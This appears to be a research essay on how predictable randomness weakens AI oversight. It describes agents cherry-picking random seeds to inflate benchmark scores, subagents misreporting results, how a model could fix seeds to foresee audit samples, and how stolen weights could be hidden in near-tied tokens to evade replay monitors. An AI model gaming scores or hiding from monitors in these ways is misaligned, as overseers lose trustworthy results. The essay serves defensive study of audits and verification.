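*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model's owner might remove a backdoor without detecting it, and compares this to washing hands without first checking for germs.

The simplest example is a program that adds numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by some fixed n, and gets 15% of its sums wrong. To find x + y safely, the user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and y − u, and then asks it to add the two answers, which cancels u. A saboteur who had corrupted one particular sum couldn't rely on that sum coming up, because every question looks random. All three answers are correct about 0.85³, or 61%, of the time, so repeating the process with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely. The user needs a source of u that the saboteur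 can't predict.

The trick works because addition has a simple structure. The proofs cover tasks whose correct answers nearly follow a linear or polynomial formula, and some simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has such a formula for recognising a face. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work for real models.

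An alternative is randomised smoothing, which adds noise to drown out the secret change. The 2022 paper proved that this works if the noise is strong enough compared with the change. But an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger change, or corrupt the model's answers for every input near the target. More training is also unreliable, since Choudhary and colleagues found that it weakened their backdoor in some models but not others.

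An attack that depends on the starting randomness is easier to prevent than to remove. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested in 2022 that the client could supply the random numbers, or that several servers could generate them jointly, as long as at least one was honest. For models with fixed random weights, a client who chose the seed could regenerate those weights and compare them with the model's. Checking the rest of the training is harder, because proving that every step was correct takes the developer considerably more work than just training the model. None of this helps much if the client also relies on the developer to design the training method.

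### How the main frameworks choose a seed

Few developers write their own generators. They use a framework, a collection of ready-made machine learning code, and usually accept its default settings. Prabhu and colleagues examined 13 frameworks and libraries and found little agreement about where a seed should come from:

| Software | Default seed |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | The operating system's random numbers, but the clock on 32-bit Windows |
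| TensorFlow | The operating system's random numbers |
| NumPy | The operating system's random numbers |
| JAX | Whatever the user supplies |
| Keras | The fixed text "global_seed" |
| TensorFlow's version of Keras | A number from 1 to a billion |
| TensorFlow Privacy, for noise added to combined results | The clock |

A billion possible seeds is just under 30 bits, which an attacker making a million guesses a second could search in about 17 minutes, and the Keras default requires no search. Such guessable seeds are a serious fault in privacy noise, though they may not matter to someone training a photo classifier at home. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) had already advised developers to use a cryptographically secure generator and never to save seeds or write them into the code.

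Of the software in the study, only the privacy libraries Opacus and Diffprivlib offered a secure generator for this noise. Opacus leaves its secure option off by default because it is slower. The option also depends on an add-on that nobody has updated since 2021 and that takes extra effort to use with current versions.

The clearest weakness was in TensorFlow Federated, which lets many devices train a shared model without sending in their raw data. It seeded its privacy noise from the server's clock. Prabhu and colleagues explain that a dishonest participant who knew the start time to within ten seconds would have ten million microsecond values to try, or about 23 bits of uncertainty. The participant could then recreate the noise, subtract it, and perhaps reconstruct other people's data from what remained. The researchers told developers about the vulnerabilities before publishing.

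An audit might not reveal a fault like this. Prabhu and colleagues ran DeltaSiege, a tool that looks for violations of differential privacy, on Opacus with and without its secure generator, and found roughly the same number of violations either way. Like any statistical test, DeltaSiege can't show whether someone could predict the noise.

### Good enough for a simulation

Machine learning frameworks inherited many of their random number generators from scientific computing, where speed and repeatability matter most. A simulation needs random numbers that give the right averages, but they don't have to be unpredictable because nobody is trying to guess them.

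A simple generator shows the difference. It takes a whole number below 16, multiplies it by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after division by 16, then repeats these steps with the result. Starting from 7, it produces 6, 1, 8 and 11, and it visits all 16 numbers before repeating. Each number appears equally often, which is useful for calculating an average. But anyone who knows the rule and sees the 6 can calculate everything that follows.

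Practical generators are more elaborate, but many have the same weakness. Someone who has seen enough output from the Mersenne Twister, which PyTorch uses on CPUs, can recover its internal state. On GPUs, PyTorch uses Philox, which passes a counter through a cipher that its designers deliberately weakened for speed, as Dahiya and colleagues point out. A good seed doesn't fix this. NumPy takes its seeds from a secure source, but none of its generators is cryptographically secure.

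A practical reason for these choices is the amount of randomness machine learning can need. A cryptographic program may need only a few hundred random bits to make a key, while training a model with differential privacy can require fresh noise for every weight at every step. Dahiya and colleagues argue that many machine learning programs can't spend as much time and memory on each number as careful cryptographic software does.

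### What RNGGuard fixes and what it costs

Prabhu and colleagues built RNGGuard to correct unsafe uses of randomness without waiting for each framework's developers to fix them. It searches the framework's source code for every function that uses random numbers, then replaces the unsafe ones while the program runs. In its static mode, it takes a seed from the operating system if the program hasn't provided a generator, and uses a cryptographically secure generator for privacy noise. Its dynamic mode also runs statistical tests on the numbers.

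In PyTorch, one pass through the training data in ordinary training took 15 seconds without RNGGuard, 22 in static mode and 132 in dynamic mode. For training with differential privacy, static mode added 16.5% to the time, and dynamic mode raised it from 55 seconds to 571. Running the tests alongside the training cut this to 374 seconds, and testing only one sequence in ten reduced it further, to 108.

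Static mode looks much more worthwhile. The dynamic tests examine 100 values at a time, and the subtlest of Dahiya and colleagues' altered generators passed a bell-curve test on 5,000, so they would probably miss it. They did catch a cruder attack, in which the researchers altered a function that sets starting weights so that it returned values with the wrong distribution. Replacing a suspect generator makes testing it unnecessary, and 16.5% is a modest overhead for privacy noise that outsiders can't reproduce. The user still has to trust the operating system that supplies the seed, and RNGGuard has to load before any of the libraries it protects.

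## Could a supervised system influence the randomness used to check it?

Evaluation awareness lets a model guess a secret that others keep. A model might also affect the secret itself, because developers increasingly use AI systems to write the software that tests AI systems, including the code that draws random numbers.

A model could weaken a secret by accident, by writing a predictable value where a random one was needed. If it has access to the code or machine that generates the random numbers, it could also tamper with them deliberately. Accidents are easy to reproduce, and there is good evidence that such access is common. Agents have also deliberately picked lucky random seeds to raise their scores on research tasks. But there is no publicly known case of an AI system tampering with the randomness of a safety check in actual use.

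### Fifty passwords

The accidental problem is easy to see when a model is asked for a password. For *Vibe Password Generation* (2026), the security company Irregular asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a password 50 times, each time in a new conversation. The 50 responses contained only 30 distinct passwords, and one appeared 18 times.

If that sample is representative, an attacker's best first guess would be right 36% of the time, which gives a min-entropy of

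−log2(18/50) ≈ 1.5 bits

Irregular's own estimate was 27 bits, compared with 98 for a truly random 16-character password. The estimate used Shannon entropy instead of min-entropy. It is probably too high, because it added up the uncertainty at each position as if the characters were independent. For a 20-character password from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Irregular used the model's own probabilities and estimated about 20 bits, compared with more than 120 for a truly random one.

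The passwords looked strong because they mixed capitals, small letters, digits and symbols, and the password manager KeePass rated one of Claude's at about 100 bits. But KeePass based its rating on the string alone, so it couldn't account for how often the model produced that password. None of the 50 passwords contained the same character twice, which made them look random but was a sign that they weren't, since only about one in six truly random 16-character passwords would avoid a repeat.

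### Why likely text makes poor random numbers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are short pieces such as a word or a single character. The software that draws each token normally uses a pseudorandom generator. The generator may work perfectly, but the problem is in the probabilities that the model gives the software.

In a random password, each of the 70 or so available characters should be equally likely at every position. Training instead pushes a model to assign high probabilities to whatever would plausibly come next. Just over half of Claude's passwords began with a capital G.

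Users can sometimes raise a setting called temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. At Claude's highest temperature setting, Irregular still got the model's most common password twice in ten requests.

Other random choices have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw numbers from 15 probability distributions. When a model wrote many numbers in one response, the median pass rate was 7%. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. The models also failed to spread the correct answers evenly when they wrote multiple-choice questions, which is a problem if a model is writing a test.

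A model can understand a random sampling task and still fail at it. *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models described a distribution correctly but couldn't sample from it. It also cites a study in which game-playing agents worked out the probability with which to make each move but then didn't follow those probabilities. Similarly, a model asked to pick five reports out of a hundred at random for review would probably favor some reports, even if it knew that each should have an equal chance of being picked.

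### What a system generator fixes

A model can avoid this by running a command that asks the operating system for random bytes. The model's probabilities affect the wording of the command but not the bytes that come back. Coding agents can easily run such a command, but they don't always. Irregular found that Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, typically used a secure generator when asked to "generate" a password, but made one up itself when asked to "suggest" one. Agents also put passwords they had made up into configuration files while setting up databases, even when the user hadn't mentioned passwords. A search of GitHub for typical fragments of model-written passwords turned up dozens of results.

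The code around the generator also has to be right. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) warns that a program written by a model must not set a fixed seed, although programmers often do this to make results repeatable. Letting the model choose a new seed each time would reintroduce its bias, since the same paper found that models favour certain numbers, such as 42.

Even when a random generator is perfect, an agent that runs it can usually read the output. That is fine when the agent is generating a password it needs to use, but not when it is generating the list of its own work that a reviewer plans to check.

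### Text that gives away its seed

A model's ordinary output can also reveal its sampling seed, a number that people might assume is secret. The software that draws each token starts from this seed, and the same seed, prompt and settings normally produce the same text. Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steganography Without Modification* that the seed can often be recovered from the text.

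Researchers tested six openly available models with 32-bit seeds. When they knew the prompt, they recovered the exact seed for 84.5% of the texts. Each token is compatible with only some seeds, so a long enough text usually leaves one candidate. With more text, they could often recover the seed without the prompt.

The method needs the exact text, the sampling settings, and either the same model or a service that discloses the model's probabilities. It fails at very low temperatures, because the next token is then almost certain regardless of the seed, and it works less well on computer code for much the same reason.

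Mächtle and colleagues studied hidden messages, which a sender could encode by choosing the seed. A model that simply answers questions doesn't normally choose its own seed, so their finding isn't evidence that models are sending such messages. It does mean that nobody should rely on a 32-bit sampling seed staying secret once the text is available, so a seed that has produced text shouldn't also decide anything that must stay unpredictable, such as which outputs a reviewer will read.

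Mächtle and colleagues left 64-bit seeds to future work, but a longer seed alone wouldn't be a secure secret, because the software in their main tests draws tokens with the Mersenne Twister, a generator that isn't cryptographically secure.

### Who writes the code that draws the sample?

AI systems now write much of the code at the companies that develop them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026) reports that by January 2026 Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code, had written no code himself for more than two months.

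When Anthropic's chief executive was saying that AI wrote 90% of the code on many of the company's teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* put the company-wide average nearer 50%. That average doesn't show how much of the testing and monitoring software AI writes, and engineers may handle that software more carefully.

The code that draws a sample is rarely separate from the rest of the evaluation code. It may be one line that shuffles a list of transcripts and keeps the first thousand, with the seed in a settings file. When an engineer asks an agent to build or repair an evaluation, the agent will probably write that line too, and the engineer may not think of it as a security decision.

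Irregular's researchers ran into a harmless version of this. They had a coding agent write the scripts for their password tests, and the agent chose a temperature of 0.7. They didn't notice at first, even though they were studying randomness and temperature directly affects how random a model's output is. The value was a common one, and their later tests at other temperatures didn't change the conclusion.

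Under time pressure, Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to debug the infrastructure that was evaluating it. The model's system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, acknowledged the risk that "a misaligned model could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". A LessWrong post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, criticizes Anthropic for then largely dismissing this risk on the grounds that it had found no evidence of dangerous goals in the model.

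The complaint has some merit, because part of that evidence came from Anthropic's own evaluations. But Anthropic also studied the model's internal activity, and outside testers ran their own scenarios, so a fault in one set of tools wouldn't have compromised all the evidence. Debugging an evaluation doesn't necessarily involve the code that draws its random numbers, and there is no public evidence that Opus 4.6 altered any result.

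### Would a reviewer notice?

A person or another program might catch a bad seed before anyone relied on it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes. The company looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of them. That is useful because engineers had missed them all, but the reviewer would still have missed about two-thirds. All of these bugs had also caused incidents that somebody noticed. A predictable sample doesn't crash anything, and whoever reviews the sample still gets a list of the right length, just as Debian's users got keys of the right length.

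People have trouble keeping up with this much code. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which agents did safety research. Each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and researchers who looked through the logs often misunderstood what had happened.

### Picking lucky seeds

The clearest deliberate cases come from research tasks that are scored automatically. Retraining a model with a different seed slightly changes the result, so someone who tries many seeds and reports only the best can make a useless method look like an improvement. Human researchers do this too, and *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) calls it seed hacking. With differential privacy, it can also weaken the privacy protection, because an adversary who can repeat the procedure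 that selected the seed is less uncertain about the noise than they should be.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 agents did this repeatedly. The agents were looking for better ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, a stand-in for people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. They could submit results for scoring as often as they liked. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, kept the one that scored best, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. The agents also found several other ways to inflate their scores, none of which the researchers had predicted.

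Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *EdgeBench*, report two contrasting examples from the development of a benchmark for agents that work for many hours:

- An agent was building a program to play NetHack, a dungeon game in which luck matters a great deal. It removed a fixed seed after recognising that more variable results gave it a better chance of one very high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its average was 484.
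- In a task about teaching a simulated robot to walk, the grader kept reusing one seed, and agents tuned their robots to it. One robot scored 301.5 with the grader's seed but averaged only about 12 over 100 other attempts.

The NetHack agent benefited from more randomness, while the walking agents benefited from less. The researchers were stress-testing unfinished tasks and revised or dropped the ones with problems. The agents had no access to the grader's code, so the NetHack agent presumably changed the seed in its own program.

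Instructions don't always prevent this behaviour. A commenter on *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* had told Claude that its goal was to do well on a hidden test set, not to raise the visible score, but Claude's last 13 submissions were still variations on one algorithm with different seeds. The commenter had also told Claude to make 20 submissions before stopping, so it may have made some of these only to reach 20.

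Other studies are more reassuring. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 records of agents working on 15 benchmarks. In 139 ordinary runs on one family of tasks, they found no shortcuts that had inflated a score. An agent did reconstruct the seed of a simulated game of chance from that family and then pick the best option in every round, but the researchers had constructed that case to test their audit. Predictable patterns contributed to misleading scores on five other benchmarks, but this category includes orderings and templates as well as seeds, and the audit doesn't count seeds separately.

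*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) found no significant reward hacking in two case studies, although 7 of the 11 people surveyed had expected the agent to cherry-pick its results. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, and the agent coordinating them caught all five. Two case studies are too few to establish how often such problems occur. The agents were also writing whole research papers rather than trying to improve a single score, which may have given them less reason to search for a random seed that produced a good result.

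In every documented case of seed picking, the apparent aim was a higher score. None involved a model changing which parts of its work a reviewer would see, or weakening a seed to escape a safety check.

### How much should this worry developers?

A model that wanted to avoid oversight may have more obvious targets than randomness. An agent that can edit the sampling code may also be able to edit the grader or delete the logs, much as a saboteur who controls a processor doesn't need to rig its random number generator. An audit sample is also harder for an agent to optimize against than a benchmark, because it usually doesn't return a score after every attempt.

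A changed seed is much easier to overlook than a deleted log. The intruder who replaced one constant in Juniper's software went unnoticed for more than three years. The lack of known cases of tampering is therefore good evidence against frequent, clumsy tampering, but only weak evidence against careful tampering. Combining several sources of randomness may not rule out tampering either, because Bernstein's objection about a source that can see the others also applies to an agent with access to the code that combines them.

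Accidental weakness seems the more pressing problem, since it is already happening and doesn't require bad intentions. It can also spread widely because thousands of developers may use the same model, which may give many of them the same few passwords or seeds, as routers from one manufacturer produced the same few keys.

It may be impossible to tell from the code alone why a seed was fixed. Suppose the script that picks each week's audit sample always starts from seed 42. An engineer might have fixed the seed so that colleagues could repeat the draw. A coding agent might have written 42 because the number is so common in its training data. Or an agent might have fixed the seed in order to know the sample in advance. The line of code would be the same in all three cases, and anyone with access to the script and the list of items could work out which ones the reviewer would check.

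## Which defences carry over to AI oversight, and what do they cost?

If someone other than the agent supplies an audit script's seed after the agent has finished its work, the sample is protected against both carelessness and tampering. Auditors then don't need to work out why someone hard-coded a seed such as 42. Election officials already choose audit seeds this way, in public.

### Roll the dice after the count

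In a risk-limiting audit, officials compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the voting machines' records. They keep drawing ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won or have counted every ballot by hand. *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (Radcliffe, 2026) reports that 16 states already used the method when Texas began its first such audit in November 2026.

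Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023) sets out the order of events for most counties:

1. By the tenth day after the election, each county uploads a list of its ballots, the machines' record of each one, and a hash of each file.
2. On the thirteenth day, people at a public meeting roll a ten-sided die at least 20 times. The state picks the rollers at random from members of the public who attend.
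3. The state publishes the digits immediately and uses them to seed a generator that selects the ballots.
4. Local audit boards, with members from different parties, examine those ballots and report what they find.

The order matters because a county that knew the sample in advance could neglect the other batches and "make sure this batch is perfect", as a Georgia official put it in WABE's *Georgia launches election audit with roll of dice*. The hashes stop the county from changing its records after the roll.

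In 2025, the dice rolls produced 54023377576816319259, or about 66 bits of entropy, according to the Colorado Department of State's *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (2025). Anyone can enter the number into the same open-source software and select the same ballots. The state has no reason to hide it, because it didn't exist until the counties had committed to their results.

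Calandrino, Halderman and Felten point out in *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection* that loaded dice, sleight of hand or a little glue can bias a roll even in front of an audience. They suggest that each participant roll 50 digits in private and bring them in a sealed envelope, a paper version of a commit-and-disclose protocol. A computer then combines all the digits into a seed, so one honest participant is enough to make the sample unpredictable.

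As with the customs officer's choice of container, the seed can hold much less entropy than a cryptographic key, but it matters how auditors use it to choose precincts. In *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, Rescorla (2009) considers an attacker who has tampered with 10 of 1,000 precincts. If auditors choose precincts at random, they need to check 368 for a 99% chance of finding at least one of the ten. If they instead start at a random place in a published table of 200,000 random numbers, the attacker can tamper with precincts that rarely appear in the table, and the auditors need to check 540 for the same chance. A cryptographically secure generator avoids most of this problem, even with a modest seed.

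A tiny set of seeds is still dangerous. Suppose a coding agent always picks one of the same ten seeds for a script that samples 5% of its work. About 60% of the items (0.95^10) will not be selected by any of the ten seeds, and anyone who has the script can work out which items those are.

### What an AI audit would need

The same order would work for an AI agent. When the agent finishes a batch of work, a system it can't control numbers the items and stores their hashes. Somebody then rolls dice, or reads the next value from a public randomness beacon, to choose which items a person will review. The dice cost almost nothing, so most of the expense is in keeping the records out of the agent's reach.

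Simpler measures help if accidents are the only concern. Taking seeds from the operating system, as RNGGuard does, would eliminate fixed seeds such as 42. Comparing the samples that many teams draw might expose repeated seeds, as comparing routers' keys did.

The agent's own output shouldn't determine the sample, even through a good hash function. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides a language model's computation into parts. The company running the model commits to the values passed between the parts, then must prove that it calculated a randomly chosen few of them correctly. If the choice depends only on the company's commitments, the company can make up a value, see which parts it would have to prove, and try another value if the faked part is among them. With GPT-2, a small early language model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. If each attempt had a 99% chance of being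 caught, the company would need about 100 attempts on average, or 1.25 seconds, to find a value that escapes the check.

Lim and Yong therefore want the random choice to come from outside the company, after an independent service has recorded exactly one set of commitments for each request. The company could still see the choice and refuse to provide a proof. Somebody has to decide the consequences of a refusal in advance, as with a participant who drops out of a coin toss.

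Election audits have two advantages that AI audits may lack. Voting software can't alter a paper ballot that is already in the box, while an agent's work may exist only as files that the agent can edit. Officials can also wait two weeks before they certify a result, while an agent may already have sent an email or deleted a database by the time anyone audits it. Holding back the agent's actions until after the random draw would help, but it would also remove much of the speed that makes agents useful.

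### Replaying a reply with the same seed

Random sampling selects which work to check. Replay checks whether a computer ran the model it was supposed to run, and relies on the pseudorandom numbers that software uses to draw each token.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over a server and wants to steal the model's weights. Uploading a terabyte directly might attract attention, but the server has to send text to customers all day, and the attacker could hide pieces of the weights in the choice of words. An accomplice posing as a customer could then collect them.

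A second, trusted server can catch this by repeating the draws. In one common method, the model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a random number calculated from the seed to each score and picks the token with the highest total. With the same model, seed and preceding text, the trusted server should pick the same token. It can process a finished reply all at once instead of writing it token by token, so checking is usually several times more efficient than generating.

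The two servers don't always agree, even when both are honest. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the result. That order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites a test in which a model gave 80 different replies when it was run 1,000 times on the same prompt with random sampling turned off.

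Rounding only changes which token is chosen when the top totals are close, though. It might reverse the order of 7.31 and 7.30, but probably not 7.31 and 5.20. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when both servers used the same seed, and that where they differed, usually only two or three tokens were plausible. An attacker who wants to avoid detection has to hide information in those few places.

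For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that less than 0.5% of the information could leak undetected. Stealing the weights would then take more than 200 times as long. This is a pessimistic estimate, because it assumes the attacker can make full use of every token the checker would accept. However, the paper gives inconsistent false-alarm rates, 0.01 in the abstract and 0.01% later, which is a hundredfold difference in the number of false alarms someone would have to investigate.

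The operator can replay a random sample of replies instead of all of them. If 1% of replies contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one. An operator who needs 100 such replies to recognise a pattern has to check 12,460, which is a small share of a large service's traffic.

### What replay takes for granted

Rinberg and colleagues list the conditions that their protection depends on:

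- The checking server is honest and can't itself leak the weights.
- A tamper-evident log contains every input, output and seed.
- The attacker has no other way to send data out, such as through the timing of replies.
- The attacker can't predict or influence which replies the operator will check.
- The attacker can't choose the random numbers that the model uses.

Without the last condition, an attacker could hide a message in the choice of seed, much like the senders that Mächtle and colleagues studied. Every token would still match on replay, because the model would have generated that text from that seed. Rinberg and colleagues require this condition in an appendix, but elsewhere they let outside attackers choose the seeds for their own requests. It isn't clear how much protection would remain for a service that lets customers choose seeds.

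The biggest gap for AI oversight is that Rinberg and colleagues' method doesn't protect against a model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, a limit they state in a footnote. If the model tends to leak a secret, the trusted copy has the same tendency and will produce the same words, so replay can show that nobody tampered with the model's output but not that the model is trustworthy.

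### Catching a patient thief

A patient attacker might leak so little in each reply that no single token looks suspicious. An operator who reacted to every mismatch would be overwhelmed, because honest servers often produce them too. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026), a follow-up to the 2025 work, reports at least one mismatch in 41% to 87% of honest replies, depending on the model.

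Their solution is a running score that accumulates evidence across replies. Suppose 10% of honest replies contain a mismatch that is too large to be a typical rounding difference. The score starts at 1. In one possible setting, it is 5.5 times as high after a reply with such a mismatch and half as high after a reply without one. For an honest server, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

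so the score has no tendency to rise on average. A theorem from probability then guarantees that the chance of it ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the server runs. If an attack raises the share of replies with large mismatches to 50%, the score typically passes 200 after about ten or eleven replies.

The real monitor adjusts its multipliers as it goes and averages seven scores, each with a different definition of a large mismatch. The chance of any false alarm is at most 1%, including the risk that the initial measurements were off. This assumes that the prompts and software stay similar to those in the initial measurements, so an operator may need to measure again after changing either.

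In tests on four models, the monitor raised no false alarms and caught every simulated leak by an attacker who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 replies. The researchers also tried the 2025 scores with the simplest rule, which raises an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. In the same test, this rule flagged every honest server and none of the leaks. Rinberg and colleagues had left operators to decide how to combine evidence, so the result reflects worse on that rule than on their scores.

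An attacker who knows the seed is much harder to catch, because they can see which tokens are nearly tied and hide information only there. The monitor caught all of these leaks from one model at about 0.026 bits per token, but missed all of them from Qwen3-30B-A3B, even at 0.030. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take about 260 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,400. The method is therefore much better at protecting a large model's weights than at protecting a password stored on the same server.

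### Logging a seed without giving it away

Nobody can repeat the check without a record of the seed, but an attacker who can read that record can hide much better.

Timing solves most of the problem for an audit sample, because the seed only has to be unpredictable until the agent's work is fixed. After that, it can be public. Colorado publishes its seed before anyone examines a ballot. Calandrino and colleagues recommend a new seed for every sample, since reusing a published one would make the next sample predictable.

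Text generation is harder because the server needs random numbers while it is writing. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping a secret key on a separate trusted machine. That machine would combine the key with the seed and release the random number for each token only after the server had committed to the previous token, so the server could not look ahead for convenient ties. This gives one of their strongest limits on leakage, but the two machines have to communicate at every token. The hashing takes little compute compared with running the model, but the extra communication may add significant overhead.

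Using long seeds and a cryptographically secure generator is a simpler precaution. Restricting access to the log wouldn't protect short seeds, such as the 32-bit ones that Mächtle and colleagues recovered from the text itself.

A check can work without a shared seed, but it covers less. Karvonen and colleagues also tested compact fingerprints of a model's internal activity, which could reveal from just two tokens that a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. But the fingerprint shows only that the right model processed the text, so a dishonest server could write any text it liked, run the model on it and send a valid fingerprint.

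### Replacing a secret that has leaked

Operators can limit the damage from a leak by replacing the secret, but the effort required varies widely. They can generate a new audit seed with a few rolls of the dice. Writing a new set of private test questions can take experts months, and evaluators who want to compare old and new scores also have to run older models on the new questions, if those models are still available.

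Evaluators could write a large set of questions in advance and use a fresh part of it for each model. They could then replace questions quickly, but each score would be less precise. If a model gets about half the questions right, the standard error is 2 percentage points with 600 questions and 5 points with 100. Splitting 600 questions into six sets would therefore make small improvements between models difficult to detect.

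Replacement also depends on someone noticing the leak. Almost six months after Debian's public advisory, about 30% of the vulnerable web servers that Yilek and colleagues tracked were still vulnerable. When test questions leak into a model's training data, there may be no advisory, so it makes sense to replace questions on a schedule instead of waiting for proof of a leak.

Replacing tests on a schedule doesn't help much to hide which tasks are tests, because new tests often resemble old ones. Reviewing a random sample of real work avoids this problem, because there is no staged scenario to recognise and the only secret is which items the reviewer will pick. But real work rarely includes the situations that worry evaluators most, such as an easy opportunity to sabotage research.

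### Checks that can be public

Some checks still work when the supervised system knows exactly how they operate. The simplest is to review everything. Calandrino and colleagues note that a full hand count of the ballots needs no random numbers, and Colorado conducts one if sampling can't confirm the election result.

Reviewing everything costs 20 times as much as reviewing 5%. An AI reviewer may make that affordable, and Gabor and colleagues found that a language model reading finished programs caught shortcuts that hidden tests missed. But full review only removes the need to keep secret which items get checked. An agent that knows what kinds of mistake the reviewer overlooks can still make them everywhere.

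A mathematical proof doesn't have this weakness. An agent could write a program together with a proof that the program meets a precise specification. A proof checker would reject a faulty proof even if the agent had read the checker's code. The agent could still exploit anything the specification left out.

Proofs can also replace replay. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves that a particular model produced every token of a reply, including the random draws. The server can't choose the seed freely because the seed depends on a number from the customer. For a model with 32 billion parameters, a proof covering 4,096 tokens took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6.4 cents. Proving took 41 to 50 times as long as the original computation, but checking took 19 seconds on one processor core and didn't require the model's weights.

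This is a huge improvement. In 2025, Karvonen and colleagues cited an estimate of 18 days to prove a 2,000-token reply with an earlier system, and called such methods prohibitively expensive. Sable still has some important limits:

- It proves the output of a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On one model, this version's most likely token matched the original's at 86% of positions.
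- Each proof reveals a little about the weights. Solberg estimates that closed weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs, so the system suits models whose weights are already public.

According to Solberg, Anthropic's FlashProve hides the weights, but it doesn't check random sampling, and each proof covers a single token by default.

Proving only randomly chosen parts of the computation takes less computation, but it makes the check depend on unpredictability again. Lim and Yong split a model with 70 billion parameters into 163 parts. They always proved the two parts that handle the input and the output, plus three of the other 161 chosen at random. This took 21 minutes on a large server without a graphics processor. If one of those 161 parts was wrong, the chance of catching it was 3/161, or 1.9%. Proving 20 of them would raise the chance to about 12%.

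Like replay, these proofs show only that the model produced the text. Solberg's system could prove the origin of a reply containing sabotage just as easily as that of an honest one.

Some important questions can't be settled by full review or by proof. An agent may produce more research than people can read, and nobody can write a formal specification of good research advice. A model's behaviour in an emergency it has never faced is even harder to establish, because there is no work to review yet. Evaluators have to stage the emergency and hope the model doesn't detect the test.
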